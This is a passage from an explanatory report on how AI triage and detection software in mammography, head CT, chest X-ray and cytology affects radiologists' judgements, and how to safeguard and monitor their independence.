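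The control group can't yet help to separate these effects, because the software never scored its mammograms. If it had, researchers could compare how often radiologists recalled healthy women with a score of 3 when they could see the score and when they could not. The trial team plans to store the mammograms so that newer software can analyse them, which might make this comparison possible. Even then, the groups would differ in another way, because most readers in the AI group read alone.

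Apart from any effect of sorting, a radiologist who knows that nobody else will check an examination might look harder or refer more doubtful cases for discussion. Lång and colleagues worried that anxiety about single reading would lead to more consensus meetings, but it did not.

### Head scans that move up the queue

In emergency imaging, sorting mainly determines when the radiologist sees a scan. A bleed in the skull can kill within hours, but a routine scan may wait all day to be read. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) describes software that moves suspected emergencies forward in the queues for head scans, chest X-rays, scans for blood clots in the lungs and stroke imaging.

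At Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, the radiologists did not know that software was reordering their list. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (*Advanced machine learning in action*, 2018) ran the software on 347 routine scans in early 2017. When it detected a bleed, it changed the scan's priority from "routine" to "stat" (urgent). It upgraded 94 scans, and the radiologists reported a bleed in 60 of them. The median time to a reading was 19 minutes for the upgraded scans and 512 minutes for the others.

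One of the upgraded scans belonged to an 88-year-old woman on a blood thinner who had been confused for a week. A radiologist read it within 39 minutes and found a bleed, and doctors reversed the drug's effect before the bleed could grow.

At the University of Chicago, by contrast, radiologists could hardly miss the software's results. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) describes an Aidoc program that flagged scans with suspected bleeds, moved them up the list and displayed a notice on the screen. The notice included selected images, so a radiologist could judge the finding before opening the scan. Over ten months, the program flagged 1,829 of 8,723 scans.

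| Average minutes before a radiologist opened the scan | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outpatients | 674 | 70 |
| Inpatients | 390 | 352 |
| Emergency patients | 85 | 72 |

The difference for emergency patients could be due to chance. Radiologists already opened half of those scans within about 15 minutes, so a flag could not save much time. Among inpatients, the median wait was 298 minutes with or without a flag, which suggests that the flags mostly shortened a few very long waits.

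These two studies can't show whether visible flags make radiologists more or less accurate. They took place in different hospitals with different software and patients, and Ginat did not measure the radiologists' accuracy. He reported that the software detected 88% of bleeds and that 86% of its flags were correct, but he judged it against the radiologists' final reports, which they wrote with the flags in view. If they sometimes deferred to a wrong flag, these figures would overstate the software's accuracy.

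*Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2023) describes the Geisinger radiologists as effectively blinded to the software's output, but they could see the "stat" label on scans it had upgraded. At Geisinger, that label normally meant that the patient's doctor had thought the case urgent. A radiologist who opened an upgraded scan therefore had reason to expect disease, but mistakenly attributed the label to the doctor. Her expectation would have been about right, since nearly two-thirds of the upgraded scans showed a bleed, compared with about a tenth of those left as routine.

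Hiding the software's verdict also had a cost. A neuroradiologist who did not know the purpose of the study reread the 34 upgraded scans on which the original radiologist had reported no bleed. He or she judged that four of them probably did show one. Had the original radiologists known why those scans had moved up the list, they might have looked again. (They might also have reported bleeds in some of the other 30, and the software could not show them where to look.)

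Sorting the queue creates a further risk for patients whom the software wrongly clears. At Geisinger, the software failed to flag 26 scans with bleeds, which then waited behind the scans it had moved up. The review notes that neither study measured how much longer such patients waited or whether the delay harmed them. It also notes that nobody knows how radiologists' performance changes over the years once they learn that the scans at the top of the list are those the software flagged.

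A label could make the reader more alert to a particular kind of mistake. *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm* proposes showing radiologists a label before they read a head scan. A radiologist who saw the negative label would know that the scan was probably normal but that the software sometimes overlooked small bleeds, and could search for those in particular. This is a sensible use of a first stage, but an experiment is needed to show whether radiologists would search harder for small bleeds or just read faster.

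### Chest X-rays and the deleted half

Researchers often use radiologists' existing readings to estimate the benefit of sorting chest X-rays with software. They rank the X-rays by the software's score, treat the lower half as normal without any human reading, and keep the existing readings for the upper half. They can then calculate how many diseased and healthy patients the new system would have classified correctly.

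Like the Norwegian screening simulation that Fan and colleagues re-analysed, this calculation assumes that a radiologist would read the remaining images as she did before. But disease would be more common among them, and she would know that software had rated every one relatively suspicious.

An invented example shows how much this might matter. Suppose 120 of 1,000 chest X-rays show disease, and a radiologist detects it in 80% of those and wrongly reports it in 10% of the healthy ones. The software removes 500 X-rays, ten of which show disease, so prevalence in the remaining list rises from 12% to 22%. The last column assumes that she lowers her threshold for reporting disease exactly as far as the higher prevalence justifies.

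| | Whole list | Half deleted, old readings kept | Half deleted, threshold adjusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X-rays she reads | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Diseased X-rays found, of 120 | 96 | 88 | 97 |
| False alarms | 88 | 39 | 68 |

The simulation predicts that false alarms will fall by more than half and that disease will be missed in eight more patients. A radiologist who adjusted fully would miss no more disease than before but would raise many more false alarms than predicted. Real readers would probably fall between the last two columns, since people tend to adjust too little. When researchers keep the old readings, deletion can only remove false alarms and correct detections, so the method could not reveal a change in the reader's behaviour, however large.

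Eisemann and colleagues made a similar calculation for mammograms in PRAIM, estimating what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Recalls in the AI group would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and detection still 16.7% higher. Some of the radiologists already read the untagged examinations separately, so their readings may be closer to those from a shortened list than readings from a fully mixed list would be. The result still assumes that radiologists would work in the same way if the tagged half were removed.

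Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays without a radiologist. Only two followed X-rays as they arrived in practice. The software recognised about 98% of abnormal X-rays, and the share of X-rays it could remove from the list ranged from 15% to 99.8%. They conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use, but their figures do not measure how well radiologists read a list after the software has removed most of the normal X-rays.

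An experiment at Changi General Hospital in Singapore came closer to observing this, because the radiologists read a sorted list. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Liew, 2026), eight radiologists reported on 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week gap, they reported on the same X-rays again in a list that software had sorted into "normal", "nonurgent", "urgent" and "critical".

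The median reporting time fell from two minutes to 12 seconds for X-rays that the software classed as normal, and from three minutes to just under two for critical ones. Twelve seconds is very little time for an expert to examine a chest X-ray and report on it, even if there is nothing to describe. But the study did not assess accuracy, so the saving could have come from less typing, less looking or both. In the second session, the radiologists were given both the sorted list and a new reporting tool, which listed the software's findings for them to accept or reject and inserted the accepted ones into a template. Each radiologist had already reported on the same X-rays without either.

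The changes the radiologists made to the software's findings are more informative. They removed at least one suggested finding in 47% of X-rays but added one that the software had not suggested in only 3%. This could be because the software was oversensitive and seldom missed anything, or because the radiologists checked its suggestions carefully and searched the rest of the X-ray less. To distinguish these explanations, Liew would need a reference diagnosis for each X-ray that did not depend on the final reports.

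### Cells chosen for the reader

All of these radiologists could still examine the whole image, whatever the worklist showed. In microscopy, the first stage may also determine which part of the specimen the reader sees.

A cervical smear on a glass slide contains tens of thousands of cells, of which only a few may be abnormal. Traditionally, a technician examines the whole slide under a microscope. The ThinPrep Imaging System, a widely used automated system, shortens this search. The laboratory stains the slide with a dye that makes nuclei containing more DNA look darker. The machine then photographs the slide, measures the nuclei, and stores the positions of the 22 fields of view that look most likely to contain abnormal cells.

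A motorised microscope takes the technician to each of the 22 fields in turn. If they all look normal, she can report the slide as negative without examining the rest. If any looks suspicious, she screens the whole slide before marking cells for the pathologist. FocalPoint, another system, works similarly but also ranks whole slides by risk and can exempt the least suspicious from human reading.

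The flags on the pathologist's list and the marks on the slides can both influence the reading, but the pathologist can still move the slide and look elsewhere. The technician has less freedom, because the method saves time only if technicians normally stop after viewing the selected fields.

Pre-selection may also change the expert's expectations. The machine selects the most unusual cells on every slide, even healthy slides, so she sees many harmless oddities and may become slower to call a cell abnormal. She also knows that if the most suspicious fields look normal, the rest of the slide probably does too.

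The British MAVARIC trial, which Henry Kitchener and colleagues published in 2011, compared this way of working with manual reading on more than 73,000 smears from women in Greater Manchester, using both makes of machine. In much of the trial, laboratories read the same slide both ways, so differences between women could not explain the result. Reading with automation was about 8% less sensitive than manual reading for moderate or worse precancerous changes, and only very slightly more specific. The researchers advised against automation for primary screening. England has since begun testing samples for the human papillomavirus first and examining cells only when the virus is present, so disease is far more common in the slides technicians there now read than it was in the trial.

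### A biased reader or a missing cell

The loss in MAVARIC doesn't show that automation biased the technicians. When the technician sees only the chosen fields, two things have to go right:

*share of abnormal slides found = share with an abnormal cell in the chosen fields × share of those that the technician recognises*

Suppose manual reading finds 80 of every 100 abnormal slides and reading with automation finds 74, a loss of about 8%. Either of two problems could explain the loss. The machine might include an abnormal cell in the chosen fields on only 92 of the slides, with the technician recognising 80% of those, the same rate as in manual reading. Or it might include one on all 100 slides, with the technician recognising only 74% because she trusts the selection or has become stricter about calling cells abnormal. A warning about automation bias would not help in the first case, because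 the machine never showed her the abnormal cells on the other eight slides. Showing more fields or improving the software might help.

A laboratory could find out which happened by asking experts who did not know the diagnoses to examine only the stored fields from the missed slides, mixed with fields from healthy slides. If they found no abnormal cells in the fields from a missed slide, the machine had failed to select them; otherwise, the technician had seen them and judged them harmless. Her mistake would still not prove bias, because she might have made it on a full manual reading too. The laboratory would also need to know how often technicians overlook equally subtle cells without the machine.

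The same problem arises in blood tests. A technician traditionally counts each type of white cell in a blood sample by examining a thin film of blood under a microscope and classifying 100 or 200 cells. An automated analyser finds the white cells under a microscope, photographs each one and assigns it to a type. The technician then sees the photographs on a screen, grouped by type (such as neutrophils, lymphocytes and monocytes), and moves any that are in the wrong group.

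The most serious mistake is to overlook *blasts*, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. If the analyser puts a blast among 30 lymphocytes, the group's label may lead the technician to accept it as a lymphocyte. The grouping could also help her notice the blast, because a cell that differs from its neighbours tends to stand out. The number of corrections she makes can't show which effect is stronger, because it leaves out the mistakes she missed, just as the number of changes a consultant makes to a trainee's drafts leaves out the mistakes the consultant missed.

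The technician may also miss blasts because none are among the photographs. If 1% of a patient's white cells are blasts, a sample of 100 cells contains none 37% of the time, and a sample of 200 contains none 13% of the time. This isn't a bias, because a technician counting the same number of cells by hand faces the same risk. Examining the photographs more carefully would not reduce it.

A direct test of the label's influence would use cells of known type and change only the group in which each one appears. Some technicians would see a blast among the lymphocytes, others would see it in the correct group, and others would see it alone with no label. Because they would all see the same photograph, any difference in how often they recognised the blast would come from the analyser's grouping and not from missing evidence.

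## Ways to protect the final reader's independence, and how to check them

A final reader can judge an image independently only if she decides before she learns what the first stage concluded. Even then, the mix of cases in her list may have shifted her threshold for calling an image abnormal. Most safeguards address only one of these influences, so a service may need several. They all have a drawback, because the first stage is usually right and hiding its conclusion also takes away useful help.

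### Hiding the first verdict

The simplest safeguard is to keep the earlier verdict off the screen until the final reader has saved her decision. This stops the verdict from affecting her, provided the worklist doesn't reveal it. It doesn't change the mix of cases she reads.

The best evidence for hiding a colleague's decision is still the Dutch comparison of alternate months, in which hiding the decision raised both sensitivity and recalls. The European Commission's guideline doesn't settle the matter, because it compares double with single reading without separating blinded from unblinded double reading. In the three studies it pools, double reading was associated with 48 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 mammograms (172 instead of 220). Some of that benefit could be lost if second readers copy the first decision, but the pooled figure doesn't show how much of it depends on their not knowing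 that decision.

The main drawback is that there are more disagreements to settle. In Cooper and colleagues' English records, there were about six extra arbitrations per 100 first-reader recalls. At that rate, a programme that screens 100,000 women, with first readers recalling 5% of them, would have about 300 more cases to arbitrate.

Hiding software's verdict from two human readers can lead to extra work and more recalls. Gommers summarises ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial in which two radiologists and a program read every examination independently and a flag from any of the three led to a consensus discussion. Compared with two radiologists alone, the three together found nearly 7% more cancers, but they needed 46% more discussions and recalled 5% more women. In a Hungarian study, an examination went to arbitration if the radiologists had passed it but the software had flagged it. Detection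 rose by almost 5%, and the arbitration rate more than doubled. In both arrangements, people eventually had to decide what to do about the software's flag, so the safeguard delayed the software's influence until the discussion or arbitration.

Hiding the verdict therefore suits a programme that collects separate decisions and combines them later. It suits a hospital less well, because a consultant who can't see the trainee's draft has to write the report herself, and somebody must then compare the two. In the small CT experiment by Acosta and colleagues, reports written without a starting draft took over two minutes longer.

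### Recording an opinion first

A reader can also record her own opinion before she sees the verdict, then decide whether to change her mind. The verdict can't affect her search or her first judgement, though it can still affect the final one. PRAIM's late alerts followed this order for the most suspicious mammograms. This works only if the worklist hasn't already shown her the verdict, and it doesn't change how the mix of cases affects her.

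Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared this order with showing the software's output immediately. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and said which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven had the software's output on the screen from the start. The other eight answered all the questions for an X-ray before they could reveal the output and revise their answers. The reference diagnosis for each finding was the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

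| | Software shown at once (one-step) | Own answers first (two-step) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final answers that matched the software's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings reported where the software raised a flag | 71% | 65% |
| Findings reported where it raised none | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the software was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the software was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
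| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays on which readers called the software useful | 36% | 17% |

(The rows with an asterisk cover only the findings on which radiologists were expected to agree best.)

The clearest sign of the flag's influence comes from findings near the cut-off. The software raised a flag when its confidence reached 60%. One-step readers reported 48% of findings just above that level and 20% of those just below it. Two-step readers reported 40% and 25%. An X-ray with a confidence of 61% should look much like one with 59%, so the wider gap among one-step readers suggests that the flag swayed them. The gap among two-step readers probably reflects real differences between the X-rays, since these readers had given nearly all their answers before any flag appeared.

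Two-step readers, who recorded an opinion before seeing the software's output, changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and revised only 5% of those that conflicted with it. The software was more accurate than they were, at 94%. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, it was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. Recording an opinion first made these radiologists less likely to follow bad advice, but they also rejected a lot of good advice, and overall accuracy was about the same as without this step.

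Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, which may be why two-step readers found the software less useful. The extra step did not measurably lengthen the task, but readers' speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate delay. For findings that needed immediate care, both groups accepted the software's flags about equally often (67% and 65%). The order may matter less when readers are already taking the most care, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the main results.

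The experiment was small and used a significance level of 10%, which is less strict than usual. The difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. Readers had one image per dog and no clinical history, and their answers did not affect any dog's treatment. A radiologist who has to explain a missed tumour to a patient might reconsider more often.

Forming an opinion first gave much less protection in Pesapane's Milan experiment, in which the advice was secretly altered. AuntMinnieEurope reports that when radiologists saw this advice only after a first reading, they abandoned a correct first impression to follow it in 61 of 180 cases. When they saw the advice first, they followed it in nearly the same number of cases (65 of 180).

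The form of the question may partly explain the contrast with the veterinary experiment. The altered recommendations in Milan were only one category off, and a reader can shift that far without feeling she has reversed herself. Changing a "no" to a "yes" about a specific finding admits error more plainly. Whatever the reason, a service can't assume that a reader will keep an opinion just because she formed it first. It should store both the first and the final decision. It could also send a case to arbitration when a reader withdraws a recall after seeing a reassuring verdict, since otherwise no one else in the programme would learn that she had been worried.

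### The forensic version

Forensic scientists have a stricter form of this safeguard, called *linear sequential unmasking*, which Itiel Dror and colleagues set out in 2015. An analyst who has just studied a suspect's fingerprint may "find" the same features in a smudged print from the crime scene. To guard against this, she examines the crime-scene print alone and records its features and how sure she is of them before she sees the suspect's print. She may later revise her description within set limits, and the file shows what she changed. She is not shown information that is irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession.

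A screening service could adapt these steps. The reader would record whether to recall the patient, where the suspicious spot was and how confident she felt. The computer would then show her the first verdict. If she changed her decision, she would give a reason. A supervisor could later check whether her changes usually helped.

The comparison with forensic work only goes so far. A confession says nothing about whether two fingerprints match, but a good program's flag does say something about whether a woman has cancer. Radiologists therefore have a reason to see it at some point. Clinical history is also relevant to the diagnosis, and chest X-ray readers did better with it, so a rule that withheld all background until the end could do harm. Nor does the radiologist have anything quite like the suspect's print, whose details could shape what she sees in an unclear image. (A mark around a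 spot is perhaps the nearest equivalent.)

Another difference is that a difficult fingerprint may occupy an analyst for hours, whereas a screening radiologist often needs half a minute for a mammogram. Gommers estimates that if about 30 radiologists were available for Dutch screening, each would read almost 270 examinations a day. Five extra seconds per examination would add more than 20 minutes to that day. A service could reduce the added time by asking for a reason only when the reader changes her decision. The forensic procedure would mainly make changes of mind visible, and none of this is evidence that it would improve diagnoses.

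### Marks at once or on request

Mammography software often lets the radiologist decide when to display its marks. Gommers and three colleagues tested this design with nine Dutch screening radiologists. Each read the same 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, under three conditions: without software, with marks that appeared only after a click, and with marks that appeared immediately. Unlike in most of the earlier experiments, the radiologists did the sessions in different orders, so practice is less likely to explain the results.

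The researchers deliberately included many mammograms on which the software had done badly, meaning it scored a cancer below 43 out of 100 or a healthy woman at 43 or above. The table gives the average area under the radiologists' ROC curves.

| | No software | Marks on request | Marks at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software's result good (102 women) | 0.899 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Software's result poor (48 women) | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
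| All 150 women | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.829 |

The software helped the radiologists tell cancers from healthy images when its result was good and hindered them when it was poor. Both effects were statistically significant whether the software's marks appeared at once or after a click, but the overall gain was not significant. The timing of the marks made no measurable difference.

Guessing gives an area of 0.5, but an expert can score lower. The area is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy image, so at 0.383 she usually finds the healthy image more suspicious. The area was this low because the researchers chose only cancers that the software rated as fairly harmless and healthy breasts that it rated as suspicious, and many of these images misled people too. The software's own scores ranked every healthy woman in this group as more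 suspicious than every woman with cancer, which gives an area of 0. In the other group, they ranked every cancer higher, which gives an area of 1. With the software's help, the radiologists' areas moved towards 0 in this group and towards 1 in the other.

The published percentages imply that the group with poor results had nine women with cancer and 39 without. The nine radiologists therefore made 81 readings of missed cancers. They recalled the woman in 22 of these readings without software, 16 with marks shown on request and 10 with marks shown at once, although these differences did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

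The experiment did not test an independent first look, because in both software conditions the radiologist saw a category for the whole examination ("low", "intermediate" or "elevated") as soon as they opened it. In one condition, the radiologist had to click to see the software's marks. Delaying the marks could make hardly any difference for the nine missed cancers, because the software categorised those examinations as "low" and drew no marks on examinations in that category. The radiologist therefore saw the same reassuring category, and no marks, in both conditions.

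All nine radiologists said they wanted software, and seven preferred to see the marks only on request. Three of those seven would also have liked the category hidden until then. Hiding both until requested would come closer to an independent first look, but a radiologist could still press the button before finishing her own search. To guarantee that she looks first, the software would have to withhold all its output until she had saved a decision.

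### Whether explanations help

If the reader sees the verdict, the software could also show what it was based on, so that she can judge whether to believe it. A common method is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the output. Showing the basis doesn't block either route of influence, but it is meant to help her notice when the verdict was based on something irrelevant.

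The most favourable evidence comes from the Milan experiment, which Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026). The six radiologists read 200 mammograms in three sessions, first alone, then with the software's recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heat maps. When altered advice came first, they followed it in 32 of 180 cases with heat maps, compared with 65 without them. When it came second, they abandoned a correct first impression in 31 cases with heat maps, compared with 61 without them. The claim that explanations halved the bias fairly describes these counts.

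The researchers' statistical model gives a smaller effect than the unadjusted counts, which correspond to odds ratios of about 0.4. After adjustment, the odds of following altered advice with heat maps were 0.56 times the odds without them when the advice came first, and 0.61 times when it came second. At these ratios, the rates without heat maps, 36% and 34%, would each fall by roughly a third, to about 24%.

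A more serious problem is that the heat maps always came last. By the third session, the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and had already worked with a program that was wrong at least 30% of the time. They may have trusted it less regardless of the heat maps. A fourth session with recommendations alone, or a random order of sessions, would have helped to separate the effect of the heat maps from that of the earlier sessions.

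The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heat maps seem more useful than they are. They changed the recommended category after the software had produced it. If the heat map still came from the unaltered software, it would have matched the original recommendation and conflicted with the false one, and an attentive radiologist could have noticed the mismatch. When software makes its own mistake, the heat map and the recommendation come from the same faulty analysis, so there may be no mismatch to notice. If the software has overlooked a cancer, there may be nothing useful for the heat map to highlight.

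Heat maps can also point to the wrong place. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* describes a comparison of seven methods of producing them, all of which were worse than radiologists at locating ten common conditions on chest X-rays. The researchers concluded that such maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

The way software displays a result can affect the reader even when the result stays the same. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, showed five trainee radiologists the output of one program in three forms. The trainees detected 68.2% of abnormal chest X-rays when the program outlined suspicious areas, 70.3% when it coloured them and 71.5% when it did both. Specificity stayed at about 89%. The software alone detected 84.6%, so the trainees were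 dismissing many correct marks, and they seem to have dismissed slightly fewer when the display was more striking. Hong and colleagues did not examine whether a more striking display also made trainees more likely to accept wrong marks, which would matter more for the reader's independence.

### Changing the list

A list with unusually many or few cancers affects the reader even when the earlier verdict is hidden. To counter this effect, a service has to change which cases are in the list.

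The most direct way to protect the reader's independence is to mix flagged and cleared images together. If the verdicts are hidden too, the reader works as though nobody had sorted the images. This blocks both routes of influence but gives up the benefit of sorting. In the invented group of 10,000 women, an ideal reader would miss seven more cancers and raise 490 more false alarms. If the verdicts stay visible, the reader can still use a different threshold for each image, and mixing removes only the effect of long runs of similar cases.

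A partial mix may be more practical. If two people must read the 1,000 flagged examinations and only one must read the rest, the service could give the second reader the flagged examinations shuffled with 1,000 randomly chosen cleared ones. Prevalence in her list would be 2.6% instead of 5.1%, and she could no longer assume that the software had flagged every image. Her workload would double, but the extra readings would also serve as a check on the cleared list. Mixing is a poor choice for emergency head scans because a patient with a bleed can't wait behind routine cases.

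No clinical trial has directly compared mixed and separate lists with the same readers and software. The order of a list can affect how well radiologists read the images even when it doesn't reveal an earlier verdict. Gommers reports that radiologists performed better when mammograms were ordered from low to high breast density, so a service that mixes its lists could still choose a helpful order.

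Inserting images with known cancers raises the prevalence the reader sees without changing her real patients. To raise the invented cleared list from 0.1% to 1%, a service would have to insert about 82 cancers among the 9,000 examinations. The earlier experiments suggest that this may not work with mammograms, and it could do harm if it did. A reader who fully adopted the best threshold for 1% prevalence would find seven or eight of the nine real cancers instead of four, but she would recall about 1,300 more healthy women. That is about 360 more false alarms for each extra cancer found, well above the example's limit of 100. Insertion would be more attractive if it made her search longer without changing her threshold, but a service can't choose which of these effects it gets.

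Inserted cases are easier to justify as a test, because the service already knows the right answers and can count how many cancers the reader finds. The test is fair only if the inserted cancers resemble those the software clears in practice, so the service should use past cases in which its software missed a cancer and show them with the software's original reassuring result. The system must remove the inserted cases before the service sends out result letters.

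A third option is to lower the first stage's threshold so that it clears fewer cancers. Taib and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with AI-assisted reading in mind, because readers in their study did worse on cancers that the software had missed. A lower threshold reduces how often the final reader's dependence on the first stage does harm, but it doesn't make the reader more independent.

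In the invented example, lowering the software's threshold to flag 95% of cancers instead of 85% would reduce the number of cancers in the cleared list from nine to three. On the usual bell-curve assumption, the flagged list would grow from 1,000 examinations to about 2,450, and the prevalence of cancer in it would fall from 5.1% to 2.3%. The cleared list would contain about one cancer in 2,500 examinations, so the reader would have even less reason to expect disease there, and missed cancers would be harder to count.

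### Checking each list separately

To check whether its safeguards work, a service should record recalls, cancers found and reading times separately for each list, along with the verdict on the screen at the time. Overall results can hide a problem. The reader in the example finds about 53 of the 60 cancers, including four of the nine in the cleared list. If she became careless with cleared images and found only two of those nine, her total would fall to about 51, which would look like ordinary variation.

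Sensitivity in the cleared list is the hardest of these figures to measure. At one cancer per 1,000 examinations, a service needs about 50,000 cleared examinations to see 50 cancers. Even then, if the reader found 44% of them, her true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 58%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 44% to 34%, the service would need about 370 cancers before the change and another 370 after it, which means about 370,000 cleared examinations each time.

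The Dutch national programme screened 874,391 women in 2024. If software cleared nine-tenths of them, the programme would have 50,000 cleared cases in under a month. At the same rate, a hospital that screens 20,000 women a year would need almost three years, and it may well have changed its software by then. Small centres therefore have to pool their results, provided that they use the same software version and threshold.

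They would also have to wait, because a woman whom everyone passes as normal doesn't have a biopsy, and her cancer becomes known only if she develops symptoms or a later screening finds it. According to Gommers, about 2,200 Dutch women a year receive a cancer diagnosis within two years of a normal result, compared with the 6,303 whose cancers the programme found in 2024. A service can work out how many of these cancers came from each list by linking each later diagnosis to the earlier verdict.

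Not all interval cancers are reading mistakes. Gommers cites estimates that 17% to 58% are visible in hindsight on the earlier mammogram, and that 14% to 35% count as missed. The ranges are wide partly because a reviewer who knows that a woman has cancer is more likely to see signs of it. A fairer review would mix the old mammograms with those of healthy women and hide the diagnosis, the software's result and the original decision.

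Blinded rereading of a random sample is a quicker check, and it can show whether radiologists behave differently when they know the software's verdict. A colleague rereads some of the cleared examinations without knowing that the software had cleared them. Telling a recall rate of 2% from one of 3%, for example, would take about 3,800 readings with the verdict and 3,800 without it. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about one cancer, so this method can't measure sensitivity. If the rereaders recall more women, follow-up is still needed to find out whether any of the extra women had cancer.

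A service could get a cleaner comparison by hiding the software's verdict from the final reader for a random tenth of examinations in daily work. The same people would then read both with and without the verdict. They would soon know about the arrangement, but they could not put the easy cases in one group, as the radiologists in PRAIM did. Because a tenth of women would have their images read without the software's help, the service would need good reason to be unsure whether showing the verdict does more good than harm.

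Some problems can be detected with fewer cases. In the earlier example, the software deteriorates and clears 18 cancers instead of nine. If the service investigates whenever it counts 15 or more, it will notice this change about 79% of the time and will investigate needlessly about 4% of the time. But the count must include cancers that the reader missed, so the warning may come two years late. The service can detect the problem sooner by using inserted cases and by running a fixed set of old images through every new version of the software.

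### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits and disregard or override their output. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on that output, which the Act calls automation bias. Much medical imaging software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment. A 2026 amendment postponed the start of this duty for such devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

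Article 14 doesn't require a hospital to hide the software's verdict, record the reader's first opinion or measure how often readers follow wrong advice. A manufacturer might try to comply with a warning and some training, but awareness is a weak safeguard. In the American trial of skin pathologists, those who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them were influenced about as much as the rest. The article also doesn't cover the opinions of trainees and colleagues, which can mislead an expert just as software can.

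In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has a separate category for radiology software that only sorts images by urgency. This software is allowed to notify a doctor about a suspicious scan and move it up the queue, but not to mark the original image or direct the doctor's attention to a particular place in it. It also isn't allowed to remove any case from the queue, so a radiologist still reads the scans it doesn't flag. A company that wants its software to display marks must seek authorisation in a different category.

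These limits keep a triage program from narrowing the radiologist's search by circling one spot. But she still learns from the notification which emergency the software flagged. The software also still sets the order of the queue, so she may read a run of flagged scans followed by a long run of unflagged ones.
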